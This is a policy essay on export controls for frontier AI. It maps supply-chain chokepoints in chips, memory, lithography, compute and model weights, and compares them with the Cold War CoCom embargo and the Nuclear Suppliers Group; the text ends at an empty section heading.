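# Supplier and consumer states in the control of frontier AI exports

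## Who supplies frontier AI, who buys it, and what can be controlled

Export controls on frontier AI are government rules about which foreign buyers may obtain the most capable AI models and the machines, chips and computing services that produce them. Governments have long restricted trade in arms, nuclear equipment and other sensitive technology, and they extended such rules to AI in stages from 2022. The controls can be effective because firms in a few countries make inputs that others cannot easily replace, and nearly every other country buys from them.

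A supplier state is a country whose firms make such an input. A consumer state gets frontier AI mainly by buying from abroad the inputs or services that run on them. Supplier states form a supplier regime when they agree on what to withhold, from whom, and on what conditions to sell the rest.

### From the lithography machine to the model

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by running an enormous number of calculations on training data. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so developers use AI chips, or accelerators, which do many calculations at once, and link tens of thousands of them in data centres. This processing power is called compute. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts chips and computing time at 54 to 62 per cent of leading AI companies' spending,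 where breakdowns are available.

Making a chip begins with lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern in light onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds machines that use it. Other tools deposit, etch and inspect the layers of the chip. The largest makers of these tools are American and Japanese, and Japanese firms also lead in wafers. China dominates refined minerals, an earlier stage of the supply chain, and produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips require.

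An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory placed in stacks beside the processor. It is the most expensive component, and in late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest limit on production. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company make it. SK Hynix's market share fell from 64 to 50 per cent in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, but Samsung took the business it lost and no fourth maker entered the market.

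Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, design most AI chips and send the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) for fabrication. TSMC makes the processor and then joins it to the memory, a step called advanced packaging. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reported that the company held a record 72.5 per cent of the market for contract chipmaking of every kind in the second quarter of 2026. In AI chips it has almost no competition. It is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its capacity remains in Taiwan.

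Most of the finished chips go to the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres there, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Cloud companies own much of this capacity and rent it out. Model developers use it to train models and sell access to them.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled market shares for most of these steps. The table sets them beside other recent figures.

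| Step | Home states of the leading firms | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Netherlands | ASML 100% | Akimitsu |
| Chipmaking equipment overall | United States, Japan, Netherlands | five firms 70% | Akimitsu |
| Silicon wafers | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | five firms 90% | Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (mid-2026) | Counterpoint Research |
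| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | TSMC 90% | Akimitsu |
| Chip design software | United States, Germany | three firms 74% | Akimitsu |
| AI chip design | United States | Nvidia over 66% of computing capacity in use (late 2025) | Epoch AI |
| Ownership of AI compute | United States | five firms 71% (late 2025) | Epoch AI |
| Notable new models | United States, China | 50 and 30 models (2025) | Stanford HAI |

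Akimitsu compares how concentrated the steps are using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure antitrust agencies use. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The memory shares in the table give 50² + 33² + 18², or about 3,900. Packaging scores 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000, while cloud services score 1,410 and the use of frontier models about 1,150. Concentration rises with distance from the final user. The model market looks open when shares are counted by firm, but Akimitsu's index for models climbs above 5,000 when shares are grouped by the developers' nationality, because nearly all the models are American or Chinese.

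When supply of an input is highly concentrated, whether a government should use price or denial depends on the input's share of cost. If an input with price p makes up a share θ of a product's unit cost C, then ∂ln C/∂ln p = θ, so a 1 per cent rise in p adds θ per cent to C. Gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip, so even a steep price rise would barely raise that cost, but a chipmaker that needs gallium cannot produce without it. Akimitsu concludes that the threat for such inputs is losing access to them. Compute, by contrast, is more than half of a developer's spending. A 10 per cent rise in its price would add 5 or 6 per cent to the total, so a supplier could do real harm through price alone.

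Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain with nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods (civilian items with a weapons use) that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps of the AI chain have one to three. Belfield adds that those companies are in five friendly places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The comparison is a good reason to think that an AI supplier regime could work with few members, though each member would matter more. If the Netherlands left, for example, the regime would lose control of lithography.

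### Licences, and rules that reach abroad

The basic instrument is the export licence, government permission that a seller must have before a controlled item or service goes to a foreign buyer. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes how licensing works. A government publishes a control list that defines items by technical specification, which for AI chips is a performance threshold. The exporter checks its product against the list and applies for a licence if it matches. Officials may refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as inspections or limits on resale. Catch-all controls also require a licence for unlisted items if they are going to a weapons programme or to military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

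A licence requirement can still apply to goods after the first sale. It may cover re-export to a third country or transfer to a new owner within the same country. It may also cover a foreign national working in the exporter's own country, as an American order on two AI models did in June 2026.

An extraterritorial rule goes further and covers goods that another country's firms make. The main American example is the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over certain items made abroad if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a plant that relies on it. Because TSMC uses American tools to make chips in Taiwan, Washington can require it to get an American licence before selling a chip to a particular Chinese customer, even though the chip may never enter the United States. A related rule applies when controlled American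 parts exceed a set fraction of a foreign product's value.

Such a rule lets one supplier state bind firms in other supplier states before their governments agree to anything. It works only if the firm wants to keep its access to American technology and that technology is hard to replace. Huawei, which lost access to TSMC under American controls, now has its Ascend AI chips made through a separate manufacturing chain.

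### Equipment, chips, rented compute and models

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for controlling hardware. Compute is detectable because large training runs need big buildings and a lot of power, excludable because a seller can refuse to supply advanced chips, and quantifiable because one can count operations. Data, algorithms and finished models meet these criteria much less well. The case is strongest for the equipment at the start of the supply chain and weakens further along it.

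An EUV machine weighs about 165 tons and has only a handful of possible buyers, so a secret sale is hard to imagine, and a rival would need decades of investment to build a working copy. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, recommends equipment controls because they keep chipmaking from spreading to more states. The controls are weakest when a supplier wants to cut off a state that already has the machines. An installed machine keeps working, although its owner will want parts and engineers from the maker, and a ban on new machines reduces the supply of chips only slowly.

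Chips are harder to follow. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025, and a smuggler can carry several in a suitcase. Governments can track them best at the factory because, as *The Closing Window* points out, they come from very few sources. After that, Ansari argues, the controls assume but do nothing to ensure that someone can check how a buyer uses the chips, spot diversion through third countries, and keep excluded customers from renting the same computing power elsewhere. A government also cannot recall a chip after the sale and can only wait for it to age. Belfield calls advanced chips hard to stockpile because new generations overtake them in years or even months. Epoch AI's measurements favour the longer end of that range. For leading designs, the median gap between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

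Customers who rent compute send their work over the internet to a data centre that may be in a third country. No hardware crosses a border, so customs officers see nothing. The cloud company, however, knows how much each account uses and can close it within minutes, although a customer who has already finished training a model keeps the weights. American rules of 2023, since revoked, required cloud companies to report on large clusters. Ansari infers from them that such reporting is feasible, but nobody has tested its accuracy against customers who try to deceive.

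Control over a model depends on who holds its weights, which are a file that can be copied at almost no cost. Brockmann notes that authorities find such intangible transfers much harder to detect than shipments, and must rely on audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Export controls also generally exempt software and technology in the public domain, which appears to include open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and no supplier can recall. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only access can cut off a customer or a country at once. Stanford HAI counts 45 of 95 notable models released this way in 2025. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes this as a move from controlling things to controlling relationships, and stresses that an administrative order can remove a model in days, faster than any customer can arrange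 a replacement. The customer still keeps the answers it has already received and can train another model on them, a practice known as distillation.

Supplier states can most easily revoke access, meaning withdraw it after allowing it, for cloud services and models, but buyers also have the most alternatives to these. Lithography machines and chips have few or no substitutes, but a supplier's control over them is mostly limited to withholding future deliveries.

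### States on both sides of the counter

Which countries count as suppliers depends on whether one looks at models or chips. Woodward and Rogoyski count only the United States and China as producers, because frontier models come from there, and treat every other country as dependent to some degree. Belfield starts from chips and lists Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea as producers alongside the United States. Both classifications are right for the technology they consider. The Dutch government, for example, can stop the sale of an EUV machine, but Dutch companies buy their frontier models from abroad. Of the four countries Belfield lists alongside the United States, South Korea is the closest to having its own frontier models, with five notable models in 2025.

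Even the United States is a buyer as well as a supplier. About 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up there, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and most of that hardware came from Asia. American imports of AI-related goods have tripled since 2023, according to Allianz Trade figures reported by The Asset. American leverage comes from designs, software, equipment and models, and from the scarcity of chips. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that chip production now limits how fast anyone can build data centres, which gives the United States more leverage over buyers.

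The Gulf states are consumer states, but they have more to offer than most because they can supply money and energy. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United Arab Emirates has invested about 148 billion dollars in AI since early 2024, and Saudi Arabia's state AI company, HUMAIN, plans to spend more than 100 billion. Electricity has become a serious bargaining asset because, by Akimitsu's figures, a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection. But other countries also have capital and energy, and the chips in Gulf data centres are American designs.

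China fits the supplier and consumer categories worst, because it is both the main target of the controls and a rival supplier, though a very uneven one. It controls supplies of minerals that other countries depend on, and it restricted gallium exports in 2023. Stanford HAI counts 30 Chinese models to 50 American ones for 2025, while Akimitsu, using a larger sample, counts 79 Chinese to 68 American. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, though a single platform is weak evidence of overall use. China is weaker in chips. Its memory maker CXMT raised its share of the ordinary memory market from 4 to 10 per cent in a year, according to Counterpoint Research, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A country that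 the United States refuses to supply can therefore download a good Chinese model today, but it cannot count on China for the chips to run it at scale.

Four questions remain. The first is supplier cohesion, or whether the few states that control the chokepoints will keep refusing the same customers when each could profit from backfilling (selling what another has withheld). The second is legitimacy, or whether consumer states will accept the rules as fair enough to obey and help enforce, given that they had little part in writing them. The third is leakage, or how much controlled capability reaches excluded buyers anyway through smuggling, rented compute, copying or substitutes. The fourth is what consumer states will want in return for accepting conditions of supply, when their outside option of buying from a rival supplier or building their own may be improving.

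## The Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

The main supplier regime of the Cold War was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States and its allies withheld strategic goods from communist countries. It began work in Paris in January 1950 with seven members and eventually grew to 17, comprising every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Members were tempted to sell what other members withheld, and several neutral countries outside the committee could make many of the same goods.

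### Lists, vetoes and exceptions

CoCom was not based on a treaty. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the founders had ever written their agreement down. Members had no legal duty to follow the committee's decisions, and each enforced them through its own licensing law. Informality and secrecy made membership easier for governments that did not want to defend the embargo in public. West German officials thought CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because France would not acknowledge it openly.

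The committee kept three lists. The lists for munitions and atomic energy caused little argument. The third covered industrial goods with military uses, such as jet engines and computers. Members embargoed some of these goods and sold others in limited quantities. They could sell the rest if they monitored how the goods were used and reported the sales.

Every decision had to be unanimous. A panel of the US National Academies, in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987), thought this sensible for adding an item to the control list, since a control needs every supplier's support. The panel objected to requiring unanimity to remove one, because a single government could keep an item on the list after the others had stopped believing in the control, and they might then enforce it loosely.

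A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its own government to seek an exception, and the members considered such requests every week. In 1977 they had 1,087 requests before them, of which they approved 836, rejected 31 and left 176 pending. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 rejected cases. It also made the most requests, mainly because American firms led in computers, which made up 63 per cent of the approved value that year. American reviews often overran the 18-day deadline, so the United States could delay a competitor's sale without refusing it. Europeans suspected that it did so on purpose, but the National Academies panel looked for evidence and found none.

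A member could also declare a national interest and go ahead with a sale that the committee had refused. One American official said that governments had done this only about 12 times in 30 years. That figure understates the disagreement, because governments could also keep difficult cases from the committee. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, for example, it took the proposal directly to other governments.

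### Aid, the Battle Act and pressure on firms

Aid gave the United States great leverage over Western Europe at the start. In 1949 it gave the region almost 6.3 billion dollars, mostly through the Marshall Plan for postwar recovery, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about 1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 explicitly tied aid to the embargo. It provided for ending American aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc, though the president could waive the penalty if cutting off aid would harm American security.

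The Battle Act of 1951 required the United States to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, unless the president granted a waiver. No president ever cut off aid under the Act. American officials sometimes approved an ally's request for an exception in CoCom because this gave the president grounds for a waiver. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the Act had deterred sales or whether Washington had avoided enforcing it to prevent a quarrel with its allies. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than the aid it received from the United States.

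Pressure on firms lasted longer. A French company, for example, needed a licence from Washington to resell American equipment. The Commerce Department could bar a company that broke the rules from receiving American exports, and penalise anyone who traded with it in breach of the order. These extraterritorial rules had worked well when the United States was the only source of many advanced products, but by 1986 they were driving customers away. The National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* (1987) records that many companies told its delegations they were looking for ways to design American parts out of their products.

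### Three disputes among the suppliers

The allies argued first over how much to embargo. The list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and members applied still stricter rules to China. *The East-West Trade Policies of America's CoCom Allies*, another chapter of the 1979 study, points out that trade with the East had always mattered more to Western Europe and Japan than to the United States, so they had more to lose. Once the fighting in Korea stopped, European governments pressed for cuts. The list fell from 265 items to 170 between March and August 1954, and to 118 by July 1958. Members dropped the stricter rules for China in 1957. These counts are estimates from national lists and interviews, and one item could cover a whole class of machines, but the direction is clear. Washington accepted a shorter common list but kept a longer one of its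 own, which put American exporters at a disadvantage.

The dispute over the Siberian gas pipeline was more damaging. In 1978 the Soviet Union proposed a pipeline to Western Europe, and from 1981 the United States tried to stop its allies from helping to build it. On 18 June 1982 President Reagan extended an American ban on sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union to cover foreign subsidiaries of American firms and foreign firms making the equipment under American licence. European companies had already signed contracts. Their governments resisted, and Reagan withdrew the order on 13 November. According to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987), the United States got a thorough review of East-West trade in return.

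CoCom survived the quarrel, and in 1985 its members settled a ten-year argument about computers by removing the less powerful ones from the list. But European officials still suspected that Washington was using security controls to serve its foreign policy. In 1986 the European Parliament urged member states to pass laws blocking American extraterritorial rules, as Britain had already done.

In the Toshiba and Kongsberg case, exposed in 1987, a Japanese and a Norwegian company broke a rule that their governments had accepted. They supplied the Soviet Union with eight milling machines between 1982 and 1984, according to Wikipedia's *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*. The machines shaped metal very precisely along several axes, and American officials said they had helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarines. Some members of Congress wanted sanctions against Toshiba.

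The scandal led the members to cooperate more. In January 1988 they set up a working group to define a common standard for licensing and enforcement, and in June 1990 they promised to meet it in full by April 1991. By then the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance that the embargo was meant to weaken, was breaking up.

### What the neutral countries gave and refused

Sweden and Switzerland, both important industrial exporters, could have joined CoCom but said that membership was incompatible with neutrality. Niklas Jensen-Eriksen's *No room for neutrality?* (2019), a study based on archives in several countries, shows that American officials worried that the two countries could supply the Soviet bloc and that, if they did, CoCom's European members would no longer see a reason to restrict their own exports.

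In October 1950 Sweden agreed to stop re-exports of Western strategic goods. Washington also wanted Sweden to limit sales of its own strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, and it restricted and delayed shipments of strategic materials to Sweden until the Swedes gave way. Under an unofficial agreement of June 1951, Sweden would avoid such sales where possible. The government told Swedish companies to hide the reason when they refused an order and to say they lacked capacity or raw materials. The ball-bearing maker SKF, which was under direct American pressure, limited its Eastern sales more than its competitors in CoCom countries did.

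Switzerland offered to hold its strategic exports to the East at the level of 1949 and 1950, so that it would not profit from the embargo. This satisfied Britain and France but not the United States, which blocked many Swiss purchases of essential goods. In the oral Hotz-Linder agreement of 23 July 1951, the Swiss accepted lower export limits on many items.

Austria and Finland had less freedom. Soviet troops occupied part of Austria until 1955, and Finland shared a border with the Soviet Union and owed it war reparations. CoCom members let both countries buy what they needed for normal peacetime use but watched the shipments closely, and Austrian and Finnish officials quietly cooperated with them. Finland prevented re-exports of Western goods but refused to stop selling its own tankers and copper to the Soviet Union. CoCom removed many of these products from its lists in 1954 and 1958, which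 largely ended the dispute.

The neutrals kept some advantage by staying outside. They made roughly half of non-communist sales to socialist Europe during the Korean War, and close to 40 per cent at the end of the 1950s. But they had no vote on the lists, and each bargained with Washington alone. Denmark was a small member, but it could join others in blocking American proposals, and it kept a fairly independent trade policy. Sweden made extensive concessions to preserve its formal independence. Jensen-Eriksen cites the historian Birgit Karlsson's explanation that Washington cared more about the content of the policy and Sweden more about its form.

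American officials were still making threats in the 1980s. According to Finnish documents from 1984, reported in DefenceTalk's *Finnish Government*, the Pentagon official Richard Perle sought to withhold night sights for anti-tank missiles unless Finland joined the embargo on high technology. In 1985, however, Congress added a reward by amending section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act so that a country outside CoCom could receive the same easier licensing as a member if it agreed to comparable controls. Less sensitive exports to that country would need no individual licence, and most other applications would be approved automatically if American officials did not act within 15 working days, or 30 if they asked for more time.

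The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) lists what CoCom wanted in return:

- import certificates and proof of delivery
- control of re-exports of goods from CoCom countries
- control of the country's own exports of the same kinds of goods
- cooperation with checks before licensing and after shipment
- help with enforcement, including in free-trade zones

Washington granted the licensing benefits in steps as a country made progress. By late 1990 there were nine benefits, though the last, a proposed licence for trade among CoCom members, was not yet in force.

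| Country | First benefit | Benefits held in late 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | 8 |
| Finland | August 1987 | 8 |
| Austria | December 1987 | 4 |
| Sweden | July 1987 | 3 |
| Singapore | October 1987 | 2 |

The neutrals most often refused to control goods they made themselves. When the National Academies panel reviewed the agreements in 1987, most of those with European neutrals covered only selected goods from CoCom countries, and none came close to what Washington had asked for. Austria enforced the original supplier's re-export conditions, but restricted its own products only to prevent shortages or price swings. That was less than Sweden had promised in 1951, when American supplies were much harder to replace. Switzerland and Finland probably went further after 1987, since the United States had granted them nearly all the benefits by 1989, but those decisions are only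 indirect evidence of enforcement.

The reward also came only from the United States. Most other CoCom members hardly restricted dual-use sales to friendly countries, so they had almost no restrictions to lift in exchange for cooperation. Section 5(k) worked as an inducement because US licensing was so burdensome that other countries valued relief from it.

### Persuasion or coercion

Two histories published in 1992 explain the allies' compliance differently. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* emphasises American leadership and a shared view of the threat. In his account, the allies accepted a broad embargo during the Korean War because they feared the Soviet Union, but afterwards they would support only controls with a clear military purpose. Washington led successfully when it asked for that narrower embargo and followed the rules itself.

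Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* argues that Washington had to use threats and promises to bring its allies into the controls, because the United States wanted controls even if it had to act alone, while its allies preferred to go on trading. These threats and promises were credible when the United States accepted costs of its own and worked through an institution. The pipeline order met neither condition. Reagan had lifted an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, so Europeans were told to give up contracts while American farmers kept their market.

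The early figures support Mastanduno on the allies. In 1954, when the members cut the list by more than a third, American aid to Western Europe was still about 2.9 billion dollars and trade with the East about 2 billion. Washington could still punish its allies, but they were no longer as alarmed as they had been during the Korean War. CoCom also outlasted the aid by decades, partly because members found it useful. Japan, for instance, could cite the list when China or the Soviet Union pressed it to sell something sensitive.

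Coercion explains more of what the neutral countries did. Sweden and Switzerland made their largest concessions in 1951, soon after Washington held up their supplies. But coercion was not the only cause, since Jensen-Eriksen finds that many officials and industrialists in neutral countries were anti-communist and did not want to strengthen the Soviet Union.

### Whether it slowed the Soviet Union, and why it ended

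The National Academies panel called CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" in 1987. It based that judgement mainly on the quality of the list and members' willingness to follow it, neither of which measures Soviet progress. The Toshiba case is more direct evidence of the embargo's effect. The Soviet Union went to some trouble to get Western milling machines, so presumably it could not make equally good ones at the time and the embargo had been denying it something useful. But it did get the machines, and France sold Poland semiconductor technology that, in the Office of Technology Assessment's view, had probably already helped Soviet manufacturers.

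Low trade figures are poor evidence that the embargo worked, because the Soviet bloc had its own reasons for buying little. Swiss trade with the Soviet Union had been falling since 1949, and in 1952 Swiss exporters did not fill the quotas that the Hotz-Linder agreement allowed. Jensen-Eriksen attributes this partly to Soviet bureaucracy and the communist countries' drive for self-sufficiency. CoCom probably delayed Soviet access to a limited set of advanced machines and computers that few countries made. The evidence does not support a larger claim about its effect on the Soviet economy, or an estimate of the delay in years.

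CoCom ended because its members no longer agreed on an enemy. As communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, Western companies, especially German ones, saw new markets there. In June 1990 the members agreed to replace the industrial list with a much shorter one and to ease restrictions on sales to Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland. The National Academies' *Elements of a New Response* (1991) proposed going further and approving most sales if the buyer accepted checks on how it used the goods. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Western governments wanted Russia's help in controlling arms sales to other countries, which was hardly possible in a committee founded to embargo Moscow. They dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement, which included Russia, replaced it in 1996.

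## Nuclear suppliers and the promise of peaceful access, 1953 to today

CoCom's members agreed on what to keep from the Soviet bloc, whereas nuclear suppliers have mostly wanted to sell their technology, on the condition that buyers did not use it to make weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has set out these terms since 1970. Suppliers later added conditions through a smaller body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and many buyers objected.

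### Atoms for Peace

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations in December 1953, Eisenhower proposed that governments with nuclear programmes give uranium and other fissionable material to an international agency (Eisenhower, 1953). The agency would guard this "bank of fissionable material" and allocate it for medicine, farming and especially for generating electricity in countries short of power.

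The United States had already lost its monopoly on the bomb, and the president expected the knowledge to spread further, possibly to every country. His plan would move material out of military stockpiles and give Washington and Moscow something to cooperate on. Poorer countries could hope for reactors without taking sides in the Cold War. Time magazine wrote that an international agency could remove "the curse of political commitment from the recipients" and the suspicion of bad motives from the donor.

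When governments negotiated the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Washington in early 1956, the suppliers promised very little. The chief American negotiator, Wadsworth, told the State Department in *Report by the Chairman of the Delegation at the Working-Level Meetings* that the statute did not oblige suppliers to provide material, put their existing deals under the agency's supervision or accept inspection. They only had to help pay for the agency's administration. India's delegate openly challenged the United States to say how much material it would give. The Americans refused, because India had reservations about safeguards and they wanted to keep their bargaining power. The IAEA opened in 1957 without the large stock of fuel that Eisenhower had described, and suppliers went on selling mainly through agreements with individual buyers.

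### What the treaty promised

The NPT, which governments began to sign in 1968, counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967, as five countries had. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). IAEA inspectors check the country's accounts of its nuclear material against what they find.

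In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members that can help others should do so, with particular attention to developing countries. Article VI commits all members, including those with nuclear weapons, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

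Article IV is broad but vague. It does not require any supplier to sell a particular machine to a particular buyer, and it does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, the two most sensitive technologies. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent, most power reactors use 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb uses about 90 per cent. Reprocessing extracts plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb, from used reactor fuel.

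Enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to enrich it for weapons. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and almost all the rest are uranium-238. Ignoring losses, reactor fuel at 4 per cent uranium-235 contains those 7 atoms in a total of 7 ÷ 0.04 = 175, so the plant has removed 825 atoms. At 90 per cent, for weapons, the total is 7 ÷ 0.9, or about 8, so the plant has to remove only about 167 more. Suppliers therefore began to treat enrichment plants differently from reactors, though buyers could reply that Article IV makes no such distinction.

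Article III left a different kind of gap. A supplier may not export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. But if the buyer has not joined the treaty, the treaty does not require safeguards on the buyer's other facilities. Such a country could import a reactor under inspection and run its own uninspected reactor nearby.

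### India's test and the London meetings

On 18 May 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had agreed to supply before the IAEA existed, and the United States had provided heavy water. In a conversation recorded in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

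Exporters already had a forum, the Zangger Committee, which had met since 1971 to decide which goods Article III of the NPT covered. But its list included equipment and not technology, and its authority came from the treaty. France had refused to sign the treaty, so it took no part and could sell to buyers that the others turned away.

Kissinger chose a small, secret meeting over a large public conference, probably because agreement would be easier. He needed France to attend, since West Germany and Japan were unlikely to come without it. French officials told the Americans that they did not want to join a "cartel" of nuclear "haves". But France also had reasons to cooperate, because it depended on the United States for highly enriched uranium and President Giscard d'Estaing was becoming more worried about the spread of the bomb. Kissinger won France over by promising that the group would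 decide only by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential. French diplomats predicted that the result would be the least common denominator, and George Vest, who handled the talks for Kissinger, agreed that this was normal for such talks.

Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany met in London in late April 1975. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, written by two White House officials, reported general agreement that buyers should promise not to use imports to make a nuclear explosive.

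The seven could not agree on how much of a buyer's nuclear industry to inspect. Canada wanted full-scope safeguards, which cover every nuclear facility in the country. France would accept safeguards only on the goods in the contract, because it thought a wider requirement would impose the NPT on countries that had rejected it, as France itself had. Britain explored a middle course, extending safeguards to any plant that handled safeguarded material, but could not find a compromise the others would accept. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, a history drawn mainly from British archives, writes that French officials also wanted to avoid a nuclear version of CoCom. By Britain's count, four of the seven supported full-scope safeguards and two more would have accepted them if France had.

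They settled the rest in November 1975. Their guidelines included a trigger list of goods, from reactors and heavy water to centrifuge technology. Exporting anything on the list "triggers" a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country. The main conditions of supply were:

- a promise by the buyer's government not to use the goods for a nuclear explosive
- IAEA safeguards on the goods
- physical protection against theft
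- assurances about any transfer to a third country
- no enrichment above 20 per cent in an imported plant without the supplier's consent

Suppliers also promised "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The guidelines had no force in international law, and each government applied them through its own licensing system.

### The buyers' objection

Countries without nuclear weapons that joined the NPT had already accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. Now a group they could not join had added limits on resale and enrichment, and even a country that complied with the treaty might find that nobody would sell it an enrichment plant. The guidelines applied only to exports to countries without nuclear weapons, and British officials had made it one of their aims to protect Britain's own status as a nuclear-weapon state. France wanted the same guidelines to apply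 inside and outside the NPT so that they would not discriminate, but this also meant that buyers gained little under the guidelines from having joined the treaty.

The suppliers considered letting buyers in. In November 1975 they discussed inviting developing countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision. They passed over Australia, a uranium producer, because inviting it would have made it hard to refuse South Africa, Niger and Gabon. The eight governments that joined in the next two years were all European. The archive page *Pages 9-11 from FCO 66910* (2023) summarises a British briefing from January 1977 that still raised the idea of associating leading developing countries with the group.

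In September 1977 the members agreed to publish the guidelines, mainly to answer the charge that they were a secret cartel, and the IAEA published them in February 1978. Buyers could now read the rules but still had no say in them. In its own account of its history, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2019), the group later wrote that it understood why outsiders objected to requirements made without them, but denied that it had tried to deprive anyone of nuclear technology.

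President Carter, who took office in January 1977, opposed reprocessing at home and abroad. His administration proposed an International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, in which suppliers and buyers would study the risks together. It ran from 1977 to 1980, and its agenda included guarantees of fuel supply, which would matter to any country that gave up making its own fuel. But the study found no technical fix for proliferation and did not show that reprocessing was useless, so buyers had little reason to give it up. The suppliers' guidelines stayed as they were. Joseph Nye, who ran Carter's non-proliferation policy, told Stewart that the evaluation had put off the question of full-scope safeguards indefinitely.

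### The years without a meeting, 1977 to 1991

The full group did not meet again until March 1991. France argued that another meeting would make developing countries think the suppliers were ganging up on them. The United States believed it had pushed France as far as it could, and France had already agreed to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, which was what Carter wanted most. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to keep meeting.

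Stewart attributes the long gap mainly to France's refusal to accept full-scope safeguards. That seems a little unfair to France. West Germany also opposed them in 1977, according to the National Security Archive, and the United States chose to take its campaign against reprocessing elsewhere.

The guidelines remained in place, and twelve more governments adopted them between 1978 and 1990. But the members had no regular way to deal with goods missing from the trigger list, and Pakistan was buying such goods. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, obtained centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company URENCO and passed them to Pakistan in 1974. He returned home the next year to run an enrichment programme, and used his contacts among URENCO's suppliers to buy equipment in Europe. Much of it was dual-use, such as inverters, which control the frequency of an electric current. Ordinary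 inverters run lifts, but some high-frequency models can drive centrifuges.

British officials knew by 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, but they did not decide to control inverter exports until October 1978, the year Pakistan got its centrifuges working. The Department of Trade had worried about the effect on other business. After the decision, officials approached eleven countries that made inverters or might be able to. They did not go through the suppliers group, partly because France preferred informal contacts and partly because they feared that the Soviet Union would use the matter to improve its position in Pakistan.

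Stewart thinks regular meetings would probably have led to more systematic controls. They would at least have made it easier to share warnings. But the group had touched on dual-use goods between 1975 and 1977 without reaching any agreement.

### What Iraq changed

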